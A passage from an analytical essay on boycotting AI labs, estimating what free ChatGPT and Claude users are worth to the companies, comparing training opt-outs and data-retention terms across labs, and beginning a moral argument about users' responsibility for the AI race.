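App data showed a sharp reaction to the Pentagon agreement. Sensor Tower estimated that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on 28 February compared with the day before, TechCrunch reported. Claude's downloads rose by 51% the same day, and it became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. ChatGPT uninstalls had roughly quadrupled, but that doesn't show how many people left. If one user in 2,000 normally deletes the app each day, quadrupling that would still mean only one in 500. App store rankings depend mostly on recent downloads, so an app can reach first place with a small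 fraction of its rival's users.

The campaign doesn't explain all of this. QuitGPT had been running for weeks before the spike, which came within a day of OpenAI's announcement, so many people were probably reacting to the news. Anthropic was also getting an unusual amount of publicity from its dispute with the government. Claude had been climbing the rankings earlier in February, after Anthropic released a new model and advertised during the Super Bowl.

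ChatGPT's user total shows no lasting damage from the QuitGPT boycott. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users on both 27 February and 31 March, though figures this rounded could hide a gain or loss of several million. By December the total had passed 1.2 billion, so ChatGPT had added about a million users a day since February, much as it had before the boycott. It might have grown slightly faster without the boycott, but the published figures are too coarse to tell.

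Investors didn't seem to mind either. OpenAI announced $110 billion of funding on 27 February at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. By the time it closed the round on 31 March, about a month after the jump in uninstalls, it had raised another $12 billion at the same price. The main terms were probably settled before the boycott grew, so this is a weak test, but the boycott didn't deter the later investors.

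OpenAI did respond on the issue that had angered people. Within days of the Pentagon announcement, Altman admitted that the company had rushed the deal, and OpenAI added language against using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. Employees and outside critics had also objected, so the boycott was at most one of several pressures. The boycotters wanted a specific change that OpenAI could make without slowing its research. Slowing AI development would require OpenAI to give up much more, and QuitGPT provides no evidence that losing users on this scale would make the company do so.

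## Whether a free account helps or costs the lab

Cancelling a $20 subscription takes money away from OpenAI. It's less clear what happens when someone who has never paid stops using ChatGPT, because OpenAI also saves the cost of answering them. Over a year, one free user is worth this much to a lab:

advertising revenue + (chance of subscribing × profit from a subscription) + (chance of bringing in an employer × profit from that employer) + value of their data + value of one more counted user − inference cost

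Labs don't publish these amounts per user, so any estimate has to combine company totals with assumptions. Most of the available totals are for ChatGPT.

### What a free user costs

Serving free users cost OpenAI about $4 billion in 2025, or 40% to 50% of its spending on inference, according to *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), an analysis from the research group Epoch AI. The analysis bases this estimate on press reports that OpenAI spent over $8 billion on inference, including about $4.5 billion on paying users. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly doubled during the year, to almost 900 million. If an average of 600 million people used it for free, each cost OpenAI about $6.70 for the year, or 56 cents a month.

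OpenAI may record much of the cost of free use as marketing. Sevilla and his co-authors infer this from a jump in reported marketing spending, and describe free access as OpenAI's main way of advertising its products. Sales and marketing spending rose from $1.11 billion in 2024 to $5.73 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts described in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). The 2025 total is large enough to include $4 billion of free use. But only $527 million of it went to Microsoft, which supplied much of OpenAI's computing, so most of the free use must have run on other companies' computers or been recorded elsewhere in the accounts.

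The cost per user probably didn't change much in 2026. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports a projection that OpenAI would spend $14.1 billion on inference that year. If 45% of that went to serving an average of one billion free users, each cost about $6.30. A reasonable round figure is $6.50 a year, though someone who asks one question a week must cost far less than someone who uploads long documents every day.

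### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026 and had extended them to more than 40 countries by the end of August, according to Mint's *OpenAI's ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days*. The adverts appear on the free plan and on Go, a lower-priced subscription. OpenAI says it labels them, keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and doesn't let advertisers see private conversations.

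At that point, ads were earning $1 billion a year, or about $1 per free user. According to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, later said the annual rate had been $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. With 1.1 billion free users, $3 billion would be about $2.70 each. This may be higher than the rate in an ordinary month, because it is based on a busy shopping period. Even at $2.70, ads don't yet cover the $6.50 that an average free user costs.

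The ad revenue from a free user may depend more on what they ask about than on how much they ask. About 26% of ChatGPT's answers carry an ad, usually when the user seems to want to buy something, according to Similarweb data reported in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*. A person who asks for help choosing running shoes could earn OpenAI more than a philosophy student who uses ChatGPT all day but may see few ads.

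In April, OpenAI forecast advertising revenue of $2.5 billion for 2026 and $100 billion by the end of the decade, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026). It will almost certainly miss the 2026 target. Even if ads had earned money at the August rate since February and at the Cyber Monday rate from September, they would bring in only about $1.6 billion by the end of the year. Revenue of $100 billion would be about $90 a year for each of today's free users, far more than they cost to serve now. Sevilla and colleagues give a lower range of $2 billion to $15 billion a year without any growth in users. At the top of that range, advertising alone would make the average free user profitable.

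Claude carries no ads, as Digiday's *Anthropic's ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026) confirms, so a free user brings Anthropic no advertising revenue.

### The chance of a subscription

OpenAI doesn't publish ChatGPT's conversion rate, the share of free users who go on to subscribe. About one in 18 users had a consumer subscription in early 2026, but that is the share subscribed at one time, not the chance that a free user will upgrade. ChatGPT's paying users, including business users, rose from about 59 million in February to more than 100 million in December, while roughly a billion people used it free. If every additional paying user had come from the free plan, about 4% of free users would have upgraded in ten months. The true figure could be lower, because employers paid for some of the new accounts, or higher, because new subscribers who replaced people who cancelled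 don't add to the total.

OpenAI had $13.07 billion in revenue in 2025 and spent about $4.5 billion on inference for paying users, which left roughly 66 cents of each dollar. At that rate, a $20-a-month subscription kept for a year is worth about $157, before staff, research and the share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft. A 4% chance of earning that $157 is worth about $6. Together with the ads, this means an average free user brings in roughly what they cost, though the estimate is generous because some new subscribers chose the cheaper Go plan.

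The table below applies these figures to three imaginary users who never recommend ChatGPT at work. It rests on several assumptions:

- The light user asks a fifth as much as the average free user, and the heavy users ask five times as much. Costs and ad revenue rise in proportion.
- The light user has a chance of up to 1% of subscribing that year, and the ordinary heavy user a chance of 2% to 10%. A subscription lasts one year.
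- A heavy user supplies a million tokens of data, worth at most about what OpenAI gives developers who share their traffic on its cheapest eligible model.
- The last user blocks every ad and will never pay.

| Value to OpenAI over a year | Light user | Heavy user | Heavy user who blocks ads and never pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference cost | −$1.30 | −$33 | −$33 |
| Advertising | $0.20 to $0.55 | $5 to $14 | $0 |
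| Chance of subscribing | $0 to $1.60 | $3 to $16 | $0 |
| Data | up to $0.05 | up to $1 | up to $1 |
| Total, before the value of the user count | −$1.10 to +$0.90 | −$25 to −$2 | −$33 to −$32 |

The least certain figures are the cost of serving a heavy user and that user's chance of subscribing. People who rely on ChatGPT every day have the most reason to upgrade, and a 12% chance of subscribing would be enough to make the heavy user profitable at the higher advertising rate. Heavy users may have a good idea of whether they will ever pay, but OpenAI can't tell which of them never will.

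### From personal use to business sales

Bringing in an employer can be worth far more to the lab than anything in the table. Anthropic's prospectus calls individual consumers a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", according to The New Republic (2026). The top of a sales funnel is the large group of people who try a product, few of whom become big customers. Anthropic told investors that people who find Claude useful "become advocates within their organizations", and that use spreads to their teams and eventually the whole organisation. Dropbox, Slack and Zoom described their free plans in much the same way when they went public.

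Suppose an accountant uses Claude at home to check a spreadsheet. She shows a colleague how it found a mistake, and soon several people in the office are using their own accounts. Their manager buys a business plan for the team, partly to control what happens to clients' data. A year later the firm buys it for everyone. MediaPost reports that more than 60% of American AI users say they use the tools for work, so many free users could lead their employers to buy a plan in the same way.

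People who use Claude Enterprise for work other than coding bring in less than $75 a month each on average, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate, a team of ten would pay less than $9,000 a year. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps 66 cents of each dollar after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, which would leave it about $5,900. That would cover a year of service for 900 average free ChatGPT users. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing in such a team is worth nearly $6 a year, almost enough to cover the cost of serving one free user.

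Anthropic had an obvious reason to make this path sound reliable to investors, and the quoted passages don't include a count of the contracts that began with an enthusiastic employee. The New Republic also reports that two customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, supply about a fifth of its revenue. Executives presumably negotiated contracts of that size, whatever their staff used at home. Without the accountant's recommendation, her employer might still have bought Claude, or it might have bought ChatGPT, in which case her recommendation mostly affects which lab gets the money.

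A user who tells nobody about the chatbot contributes much less. If the accountant checked her spreadsheets at home and never mentioned it, her firm would have little new reason to buy Claude. The firm might still pay for an official version if it found many of its staff already using a chatbot, but she would be only one of them, whereas her recommendation to a manager could decide whether the firm buys. For a free user who wants to help a lab as little as possible, what they recommend at work matters more than whether they block ads.

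Free access can also create a business user directly. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*, NickLaing (2026) recommends considering a boycott but discloses that his organisation, OneDay Health, received free OpenAI API credits. OneDay Health still uses OpenAI's model in a tool that helps with clinical decisions.

### Should free users join a boycott?

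QuitGPT mainly asked people to cancel their subscriptions, but the historian Rutger Bregman, who promoted the campaign, also urged free users to leave. "Delete the app, because your conversations still feed the machine," he wrote in the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*. One person's conversations add very little to a model, though, and users can opt out of training. A better reason to leave is that it removes them from the weekly user count and the advertising audience, as long as they also stop using the website.

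Andreas Jessen, who had no subscription, asked in the forum thread whether he should leave too. He thought his departure would save OpenAI computing power but might make investors less confident in it. Ebenezer Dukakis, another forum user, argued that someone who uses a free account and blocks ads adds costs without adding revenue. By that reasoning, a boycotter should avoid giving OpenAI money but doesn't necessarily have to avoid all its products.

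Michael Dickens was unsure but leaned towards thinking free use was bad. He agreed that it lowers OpenAI's gross profit, but thought higher user numbers make it easier to raise money, which he considered more important at the time. NickLaing also guessed that losing users hurts OpenAI more than saving on computing helps it, because the labs are competing for investors. Another commenter, Dandré, recommended avoiding the free plan because OpenAI could train on the conversations or make money from them in other ways.

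Dickens's argument depends on how much investors care about free users. At the average valuation per user in March 2026, one more weekly user would have brought OpenAI about $136 in funding, but most of that value surely came from paying users. If investors attributed a tenth of it to free users, who made up about 93% of all users, one more free user would have brought in about $15.

If OpenAI raised a similar funding round every year, $15 would more than cover the $6.50 it costs to serve an average free user, but it would cover less than half the $33 it costs to serve a heavy user who blocks ads and never pays. Dickens and Laing are therefore probably right about most free users, while Dukakis may be right about the small group of heavy users who block ads and never pay. If investors attributed only 1% of the value to free users, the $15 would fall to $1.50, and even an average user who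 never subscribed would cost OpenAI money.

OpenAI's decision to keep its free plan is another reason to side with Dickens and Laing. It could save billions of dollars a year by closing the plan, so it must expect free users as a group to be worth more than those savings. Some individual users may still cost more than they are worth, just as a shop can profit from free samples even if some people take one every day and never buy anything.

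Dukakis replied that free use also lowers the conversion rate, which could make it harder to raise money. A lower rate would have that effect only if investors looked at it on its own, or expected the total audience to reach a fixed size regardless of how many users the lab had now. Otherwise, the larger audience cancels out the lower rate. Suppose a lab has 100 users and 10 of them pay. One more free user lowers the paying share from 10% to about 9.9%. An investor who expects the number of users to double would have forecast 20 paying users out of 200 before, and now forecasts 20 out of 202.

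### Running up the computing bill

If heavy users with ad blockers cost OpenAI money, people who want to hurt it could ask as many questions as possible. On the assumptions above, a million such users would cost it about $33 million a year, or about 0.2% of the inference spending projected for 2026. OpenAI could easily absorb that loss, since it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). It also has simple ways to reduce the loss. Free plans have usage limits, and a lab can send free users' questions to smaller models. At OpenAI's list prices, its small Luna model costs roughly a twentieth as much per token as the larger Sol.

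An additional question may also cost the lab less than the average question. Anthropic, for example, must pay Google and Amazon a total of $221 billion for cloud computing "regardless of actual usage", according to thezvi. If a free user's question runs on machines that would otherwise be idle, it adds little to what Anthropic pays.

The tactic would work better when computing power is scarce. Anthropic says customer demand has consistently exceeded its available computing power, and that all its work draws on the same pool. An additional free question could therefore delay a paying customer's request or a research experiment, and someone who fears the AI race would want research delayed. But Anthropic decides who waits, and it would probably restrict free users before delaying the training of its next model.

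Protesters who send a lab large numbers of free questions could even encourage it to build more data centres. Their questions would look like ordinary demand in OpenAI's totals unless it found a way to identify them, and Friar has presented growth in computing power, adoption and revenue as closely linked. Techzine's *OpenAI points to revenue growth to dispel doubts about the company* reports that OpenAI's computing capacity rose from about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, and that she argued having more of it earlier would have brought in customers and revenue faster. OpenAI has other reasons to expand besides free use, and it was already raising its plans. It told investors in February 2026 to expect about $600 billion in computing costs, and in July it put the figure at $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

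Labs must pay for the computing power they have reserved, so low demand is more dangerous to them than high demand. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers are free to leave, while Anthropic is bound by its cloud contracts. When a paying customer leaves, Anthropic loses revenue it needs for those contracts. The loss of a free user reduces revenue little or not at all, but it leaves a lab with less demand to cite when it orders more computing power.

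### Keeping to older models

The PauseAI sympathiser's idea of using only older models is hard to carry out on a free plan, because the lab chooses which models to offer and when to retire them. Older models aren't necessarily cheaper to run, so using them might raise or lower the user's cost to the lab. The lab could still show the user ads.

For paying customers, the tactic could backfire. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI earned about $2 billion in gross profit during the four months when GPT-5 was its main model, after spending about $5 billion on research in the four months before its release. OpenAI had to replace GPT-5 before the model had earned back even that research spending. If customers were content with older models longer, each model would have more time to earn back its development cost, and the lab would have more money for the next one.

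Keeping to older models is more likely to slow the race if many people do it. OpenAI replaced GPT-5 quickly because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months, and labs fear that users will move to whichever model is best. If most users ignored new releases, a lab would gain fewer customers by releasing a model first, and its rivals would have less reason to hurry. A few free users wouldn't noticeably change that incentive.

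OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.2 suggests that weak demand for a new model may not persuade a lab to slow down. After the model's disappointing launch, OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion through the end of November 2026, nearly 20% below its internal forecast for the quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. OpenAI was already preparing new models for cybersecurity and other markets, and planned to show ads in ChatGPT more widely. OpenAI might respond differently to a boycott, since these customers were disappointed in GPT-6.2 rather than opposed to more powerful AI. But its plans suggest that a lab short of revenue may release more models and try to earn more from its free users.

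As an alternative, Dukakis suggested in the forum thread that a non-profit could run a chatbot on open models and donate any surplus to research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Its users could pay for a chatbot without giving a frontier lab subscription revenue or another weekly user. They might still help whoever made the open model by making it more popular.

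## What data opt-outs and privacy tiers stop

ChatGPT users who don't want OpenAI to train on their conversations can turn off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting and still keep their chat history. Other companies offer similar settings, but with different exceptions and different rules for older conversations.

### What each company may train on

Most AI companies train on individuals' chats by default but not on business customers' data. The ChatGPT terms in this table come from OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, and those for Copilot, a coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, come from GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026).

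| Service | Default for individuals | How to refuse | Business or paid API use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI trains on Free, Plus and Pro chats | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | No training by default |
| Claude | Anthropic trains on Free, Pro and Max chats | Turn off model improvement | No training by default |
| Gemini | Google trains on app chats and unpaid API use | Turn off Keep Activity in the app, or set up billing for the API | No training on paid API use |
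| Grok | SpaceXAI trains on chats | Turn off "Improve the model" | Nothing stored under zero data retention |
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub trains on Free, Pro and Pro+ use | Opt out under "Privacy" | No training on Business or Enterprise use |

Meta seems to be the hardest company to withhold data from. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) compares the policies of six American developers and finds no clear way to opt out at Meta or Google. Meta may also combine a person's chats with data about them from its other products.

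The Keep Activity setting in Google's Gemini app controls whether chats are used for training, though few people would guess that from its name. Google still keeps chats for 72 hours when the setting is off, according to an automated assessment by Terms.Law (2026). If human reviewers have seen a chat, Google may keep it for up to three years even if the user deletes it, because it stores reviewed chats separately from people's accounts (Google, 2025). TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* reports that users who turn the setting off also lose any chat they don't continue within 72 hours.

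Developers who use Gemini through the API get different terms depending on whether they have set up billing. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), Google could use prompts and answers from unpaid services to develop its products and models, and human reviewers could read them. Google did not use data from paid services this way, and it applied the paid terms to everyone in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, even for free use. The 2025 version extends the paid terms to all of a developer's API use, including free use, once they activate a billing account.

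GitHub began training on individual Copilot users' data on 24 April 2026. The data includes what developers type, the code around the cursor, file names, and the suggestions they keep or change. GitHub had already trained on data from Microsoft's employees, and says this brought "meaningful improvements", including developers accepting more of Copilot's suggestions, though it gives no figures.

GitHub doesn't train on private code "at rest", meaning code that is only stored on its site. But if the shop developer asks Copilot to fix her private payment code, GitHub may train on the parts Copilot reads, unless she has opted out.

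### Anthropic's change of August 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train on consumer chats and coding sessions unless the user turned the setting off. Until then, it had done so only if the user explicitly agreed. New users would choose when they signed up, and existing users would choose in a pop-up by 28 September, a deadline that Anthropic later moved to 8 October. After that, existing users had to choose before they could keep using Claude.

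Anthropic presented the change to Claude.ai's data consent model as giving users a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes it more informatively as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Users could refuse under either system, but under the new one, anyone who ignored the setting would supply training data.

The new terms covered new chats, and old chats once the user added a message to them, so someone who resumed a year-old conversation about an illness could make it available for training without realising.

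According to heise online, Anthropic justified keeping the data for five years instead of 30 days by saying that models released today began development 18 to 24 months earlier. It also said that consistent data over a longer period makes models' behaviour more stable. Development time alone would justify keeping data for about two years, so the other three years depend on the vaguer argument about consistency.

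The 30-day limit starts only when a user deletes a chat. Until then, Claude keeps it in their history. Under Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a deleted chat from its back-end systems within 30 days. The five-year limit applies to de-identified copies that Anthropic may keep in its training systems.

Anthropic said the data would help it detect scams and abuse, and would make later models better at coding, analysis and reasoning. A user who fears the AI race might want to help with the first aim and not the second, but the setting doesn't let them choose one without the other.

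### When a lab can use a chat despite an opt-out

The most common exception is probably the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. If a user clicks either one, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, a click lets Anthropic store the whole conversation for up to five years and train on it, after separating it from the user's identity.

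Suppose the shop developer has opted out, spends an hour working on her payment code with a chatbot, and gives the last answer a thumbs-down because it was too long. The thumbs-down releases the whole conversation to the lab, including her code, despite the opt-out. If she had typed "too long" instead, the opt-out would still have covered the conversation.

Business accounts have the same exception. Anthropic's business version of *Is my data used for model training?* says the company may train on conversations that employees rate, but the owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can remove the rating buttons.

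Anthropic can also use conversations that its systems flag for safety review. It may train models for its Safeguards team on them, to better detect violations of its rules. It can keep flagged conversations for two years, and the scores its safety systems gave them for seven years. Someone worried about the AI race may not mind much, since better misuse detection doesn't obviously make Claude more capable.

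OpenAI has a comparable exception for Daybreak, its programme for people doing sensitive cybersecurity work. It may use their Daybreak sessions to improve its models even if they have opted out of training, which it says helps strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. The opt-out still applies to their other chats.

Some exceptions have their own settings. OpenAI's coding tool Codex has one called "Include environments", which controls whether OpenAI can train on additional material from the environment the agent works in. Turning off training in ChatGPT doesn't change this setting. ChatGPT's voice mode also has its own setting, and people who use ChatGPT without logging in have to opt out in each browser.

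OpenAI doesn't train on temporary ChatGPT chats but may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If a user saves one, it becomes an ordinary chat and follows their usual setting. Google doesn't train on Gemini's temporary chats either and keeps them for up to 72 hours, according to PhoneArena's *Gemini update adds private Temporary Chats and smarter personalization*. Anthropic doesn't train on Claude's equivalent, incognito chats, even when the user's setting allows training.

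### Conversations from before the opt-out

A user who opts out today may have years of earlier chats, and the companies make different promises about them. Anthropic's promise goes furthest, since it won't use earlier chats in future training once the user turns the setting off, though training runs already under way will still include them. OpenAI promises only that it won't train on new conversations. GitHub says it stops collecting data after the user opts out, but makes no promise about what it has already collected.

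None of these companies offers to remove a conversation's influence from a model already trained on it. The model's weights also reflect the rest of its training data, and deleting the lab's copy of the conversation doesn't change them.

ChatGPT users who want to keep old chats out of later models can delete those chats. OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days, unless it keeps them for security or legal reasons or has already de-identified them and separated them from the account. For example, *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in language models, reports that in May 2025 a US federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats even if users had deleted them. The order didn't give OpenAI any new right to train on those chats.

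### Zero data retention and its limits

A zero data retention contract gives an organisation more protection than a training opt-out, because the lab can't later train on text it no longer has, and a court can't order the lab to hand it over.

A lab can withdraw the option of zero data retention. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all prompts and answers from that model for at least 30 days, even for customers with zero data retention agreements. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the same rule to Fable 5.1 and 5.2, released later that year. Customers could still have zero data retention on older models.

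One reason Anthropic gave in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* is that an attacker can spread a cyberattack over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each request and then discards it may miss the pattern. The company also said it had never trained on business data without explicit permission and never would.

Banks and other regulated companies found the rule hard to accept. After consulting more than 100 customers, Anthropic designed a system that lets a company keep the records in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software scans the records for misuse and sends any warnings to the customer's staff. Anthropic offered eligible customers zero data retention on the Fable models until the system was ready.

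Individual users had no such bargaining power. They can opt out of training, but Anthropic doesn't offer them a plan under which it stores nothing.

### Grok Build's uploads

Users generally have to trust that a privacy setting works, but the security researcher who reported Grok Build's uploads in July 2026 tested one by checking what the tool sent to SpaceXAI. Gergely quotes the findings at length in *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*.

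The researcher gave Grok Build a folder of code and told it to reply "OK" without reading any files. Grok Build uploaded the whole folder anyway, including the code's full change history. The researcher confirmed this by recovering from the upload a file they had planted with a unique marker. In another test, with 12 gigabytes of random files, the tool sent more than 5 gigabytes to SpaceXAI's storage, although the exchange with the model needed only 192 kilobytes. Grok Build also sent the contents of a file used for passwords and access keys without redacting them.

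With "Improve the model" turned off, SpaceXAI's server still sent the tool a setting that showed uploads as enabled. The researcher said the evidence showed that the company had received and stored the code, but did not show that it had trained on the code.

SpaceXAI stopped the uploads remotely within days. According to CyberInsider, it acknowledged that during the tool's early testing it had kept coding data by default for everyone without a zero data retention agreement, but said it had always respected the choice of users who disabled uploads in Grok Build. Both accounts could be true, because the researcher had tested the training setting, while SpaceXAI was referring to a separate privacy command that Gergely says it hadn't told users about. If so, SpaceXAI may have kept its promise about training while storing code that users thought they had protected.

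Gergely points out that the history of changes would be useful for training a model but useless for debugging, the reason Elon Musk gave for keeping data. Gergely still thinks the most likely cause was a few engineers trying to make debugging easier.

SpaceXAI published the tool's source code on 15 July so that developers could see what it sends. But they can't check whether the company deleted their uploaded code as promised. Axios noted that it was also unclear how many users the uploads had affected, how long SpaceXAI had stored their code, and whether anyone had looked at it.

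Any coding agent that runs on a company's servers has to send the company the code it reads, so an opt-out can't keep that code on the user's computer. An opt-out also can't prevent security failures. *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* (Dent, 2026) reports that in November another flaw in Grok Build leaked sensitive data from thousands of users, including the tool's own maker, by then renamed SpaceXSI.

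### Cursor and "third-party training"

A company's promise can also come to mean little after it finds a new partner or owner. In May 2026, Cursor's Slack listing stated that nobody would keep or train on the data of users who turned on Privacy Mode. For other users, Cursor might store "limited usage and code data" to improve its product, "but never for third-party training".

Less than two months later, SpaceXAI, then still a separate company from Cursor, released Grok 4.5, which the two had trained on trillions of tokens from Cursor's records. Few users would have expected "third-party training" to exclude a model that another company sells under its own name, though Cursor could argue that it was training its own model with a partner. Trillions of tokens also don't sound like limited data. If Cursor kept the rest of its promise, none of the data came from people who had Privacy Mode on.

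The companies set some limits on sharing before the sale closed. The Next Web's *xAI told staff to stop mingling with Cursor employees* reported in May that xAI's engineers could share data and code with Cursor to train the joint model. Each company could use the other's intellectual property only for that model.

Cursor's staff later looked into whether SpaceX had received confidential data for AI training. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that Cursor engineers discovered a potential problem in the weeks before SpaceX's AI unit introduced Grok Bot, a personal agent Cursor was developing, in August. The investigation doesn't establish that any confidential data was transferred or used in training.

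SpaceX now owns both Cursor and the maker of Grok, so a promise about third parties no longer stops data from passing between them. Three days after the purchase closed, Cursor launched Origin, a service that stores customers' code. *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Origin was on by default for paid plans, but Cursor had published no terms for how it would use the data.

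GitHub tells users in its terms that its parent company, Microsoft, may train on their Copilot data, and that an opt-out still applies to anything GitHub shares with Microsoft.

### How many people opt out

No lab appears to have published the share of its users who opt out. The closest evidence is a small study of students, *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), in which four named participants opted out and five kept the default. One of the five had intended to opt out but changed their mind after reading a description of the setting that matched ChatGPT's. The real share is probably lower than four in nine, because the researchers showed the students the setting, while most people would have to look for it.

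Earlier interviews suggest that inconvenience may deter some users from opting out. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) reports interviews with ChatGPT users from a time when people who wanted to opt out and keep their chat history had to fill in a form linked from an OpenAI help article. One participant said they probably wouldn't bother with a form that was hard to find. Another thought OpenAI shouldn't train on their data because they paid for ChatGPT, although its terms made no exception for subscribers.

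OpenAI has since made opting out much easier, but training is still on by default. Anthropic and GitHub also chose to turn training on by default, presumably because they expected far fewer users to take part if they had to opt in.

It's less clear how much a high opt-out rate would hurt a lab. Under the power law used earlier, a model's error would rise by only about 1% if a tenth of users withheld their data. The damage could be greater if programmers and scientists opted out more often than others.

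### What the settings leave open

The next table shows what a lab still receives under each setting. A local model is one that a person downloads and runs on their own computer.

| What the lab gets | Default free account | Training opt-out | Temporary chat | Business plan or API | Zero data retention | Local open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to train on | Yes | No, with exceptions | No, unless saved | No, by default | No | No |
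| Ratings to train on | Yes | If the user clicks | Possibly | If the user clicks | Unlikely | No |
| Activity data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| One more counted user | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but probably not for the API | As for business | No |
| An audience for ads | In ChatGPT | In ChatGPT | Possibly, in ChatGPT | No | No | No |
| A chance of sales at work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often already a sale | Already a sale | Very little |
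| Revenue | Only from subscribers | Only from subscribers | Only from subscribers | Yes | Yes | No |

An opt-out mainly stops training on text. It also keeps most implicit feedback out of training, because complaints and corrections are part of the conversation. At OpenAI, it also stops staff from reading a user's chats to improve the company's models, though they can still read them to investigate abuse, provide support or deal with legal matters.

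The lab still receives activity data under opt-outs and privacy tiers. Even for paid API use, Google's 2024 terms let it collect the number of tokens in each prompt and answer, along with errors and device details. These records could show Google which features are popular or failing, though they would be of little use for training a model to answer questions. OpenAI controls ad personalisation separately from training, so a person who opts out of training can still see personalised ads.

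A business plan protects data by default, but the lab can gain much more from the subscription than it loses in data. On the earlier estimates, a heavy user's conversations are worth up to $1 a year to OpenAI, while an employee who uses Claude Enterprise for non-coding work might earn Anthropic nearly $600 a year after costs. Someone who buys a business plan only to keep their chats out of training therefore probably helps the lab far more than if they had left training on. A free account with training turned off would keep the same chats out of training at no charge.

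Employers often have other reasons to pay. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* (2026) allows staff to use Copilot on the university's code only through Business or Enterprise licences, unless they turn off training on a personal plan and get written approval first. A programmer there who uses Copilot at work can't easily avoid giving GitHub revenue, but the university made that choice.

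Users can sometimes get data protection while paying the lab little or nothing. A developer who sets up billing for the Gemini API but stays within the free allowance gets the paid data terms without paying Google anything. Someone who spends two dollars on OpenAI's API instead of using ChatGPT keeps their text out of training by default, sees none of OpenAI's ads, and probably doesn't add to its weekly user count.

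## Whether unpaid users share moral responsibility

A free account with training turned off keeps back most of what a user could give a lab, but the user still adds to its weekly total. Someone who thinks the AI race is dangerous might feel guilty about this, or might think it absurd to blame one person in a billion. The argument for blaming them runs like this:

1. The AI race wrongly exposes people to serious risks.
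2. Using a frontier lab's model contributes to the race, even if the user pays nothing.
3. It is wrong to contribute knowingly to a wrong like this without a sufficient reason.
4. So anyone who knows all this and uses such a model without a sufficient reason acts wrongly.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

### Is the race wrong?

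One of the two objections to the first premise is that the danger is small or remote. Anthropic warns of existential risks in its prospectus, which suggests that the fear isn't eccentric. But companies list almost anything that could go wrong in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

Others accept that the danger is serious but deny that the labs wrong anyone by creating it. Drivers expose pedestrians to some risk without wronging them, because the risk is small and nearly everyone benefits from roads. A defender of the labs could say that advanced AI will bring better medicine and more wealth to the people it endangers. Critics can reply that those people never agreed to the exchange, and that the risk may be far larger than any a driver imposes.

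A lab can also argue that stopping alone would achieve nothing because its rivals would carry on. Individual users make the same excuse, but it is much weaker coming from one of a handful of frontier companies than from one of a billion customers.

If the first premise is false, there is no wrong for users to share responsibility for. But the rest of the argument is mainly a problem for worried users, who believe the premise is true.

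### A small chance of a large effect

The usual objection to the second premise is that one user makes no difference. Philosophers have debated this kind of objection for decades, mostly using the example of people who buy factory-farmed chicken.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference*, imagines a butcher who orders a crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing. But a customer has a 1 in 25 chance of making the difference between one order and the next, and if they do, the farm raises 25 more chickens. The expected effect of buying a chicken is therefore one more chicken:

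1/25 × 25 = 1

The result is the same whether the butcher orders 100 or 1,000 at a time, because the chance of triggering an order falls as its size rises.

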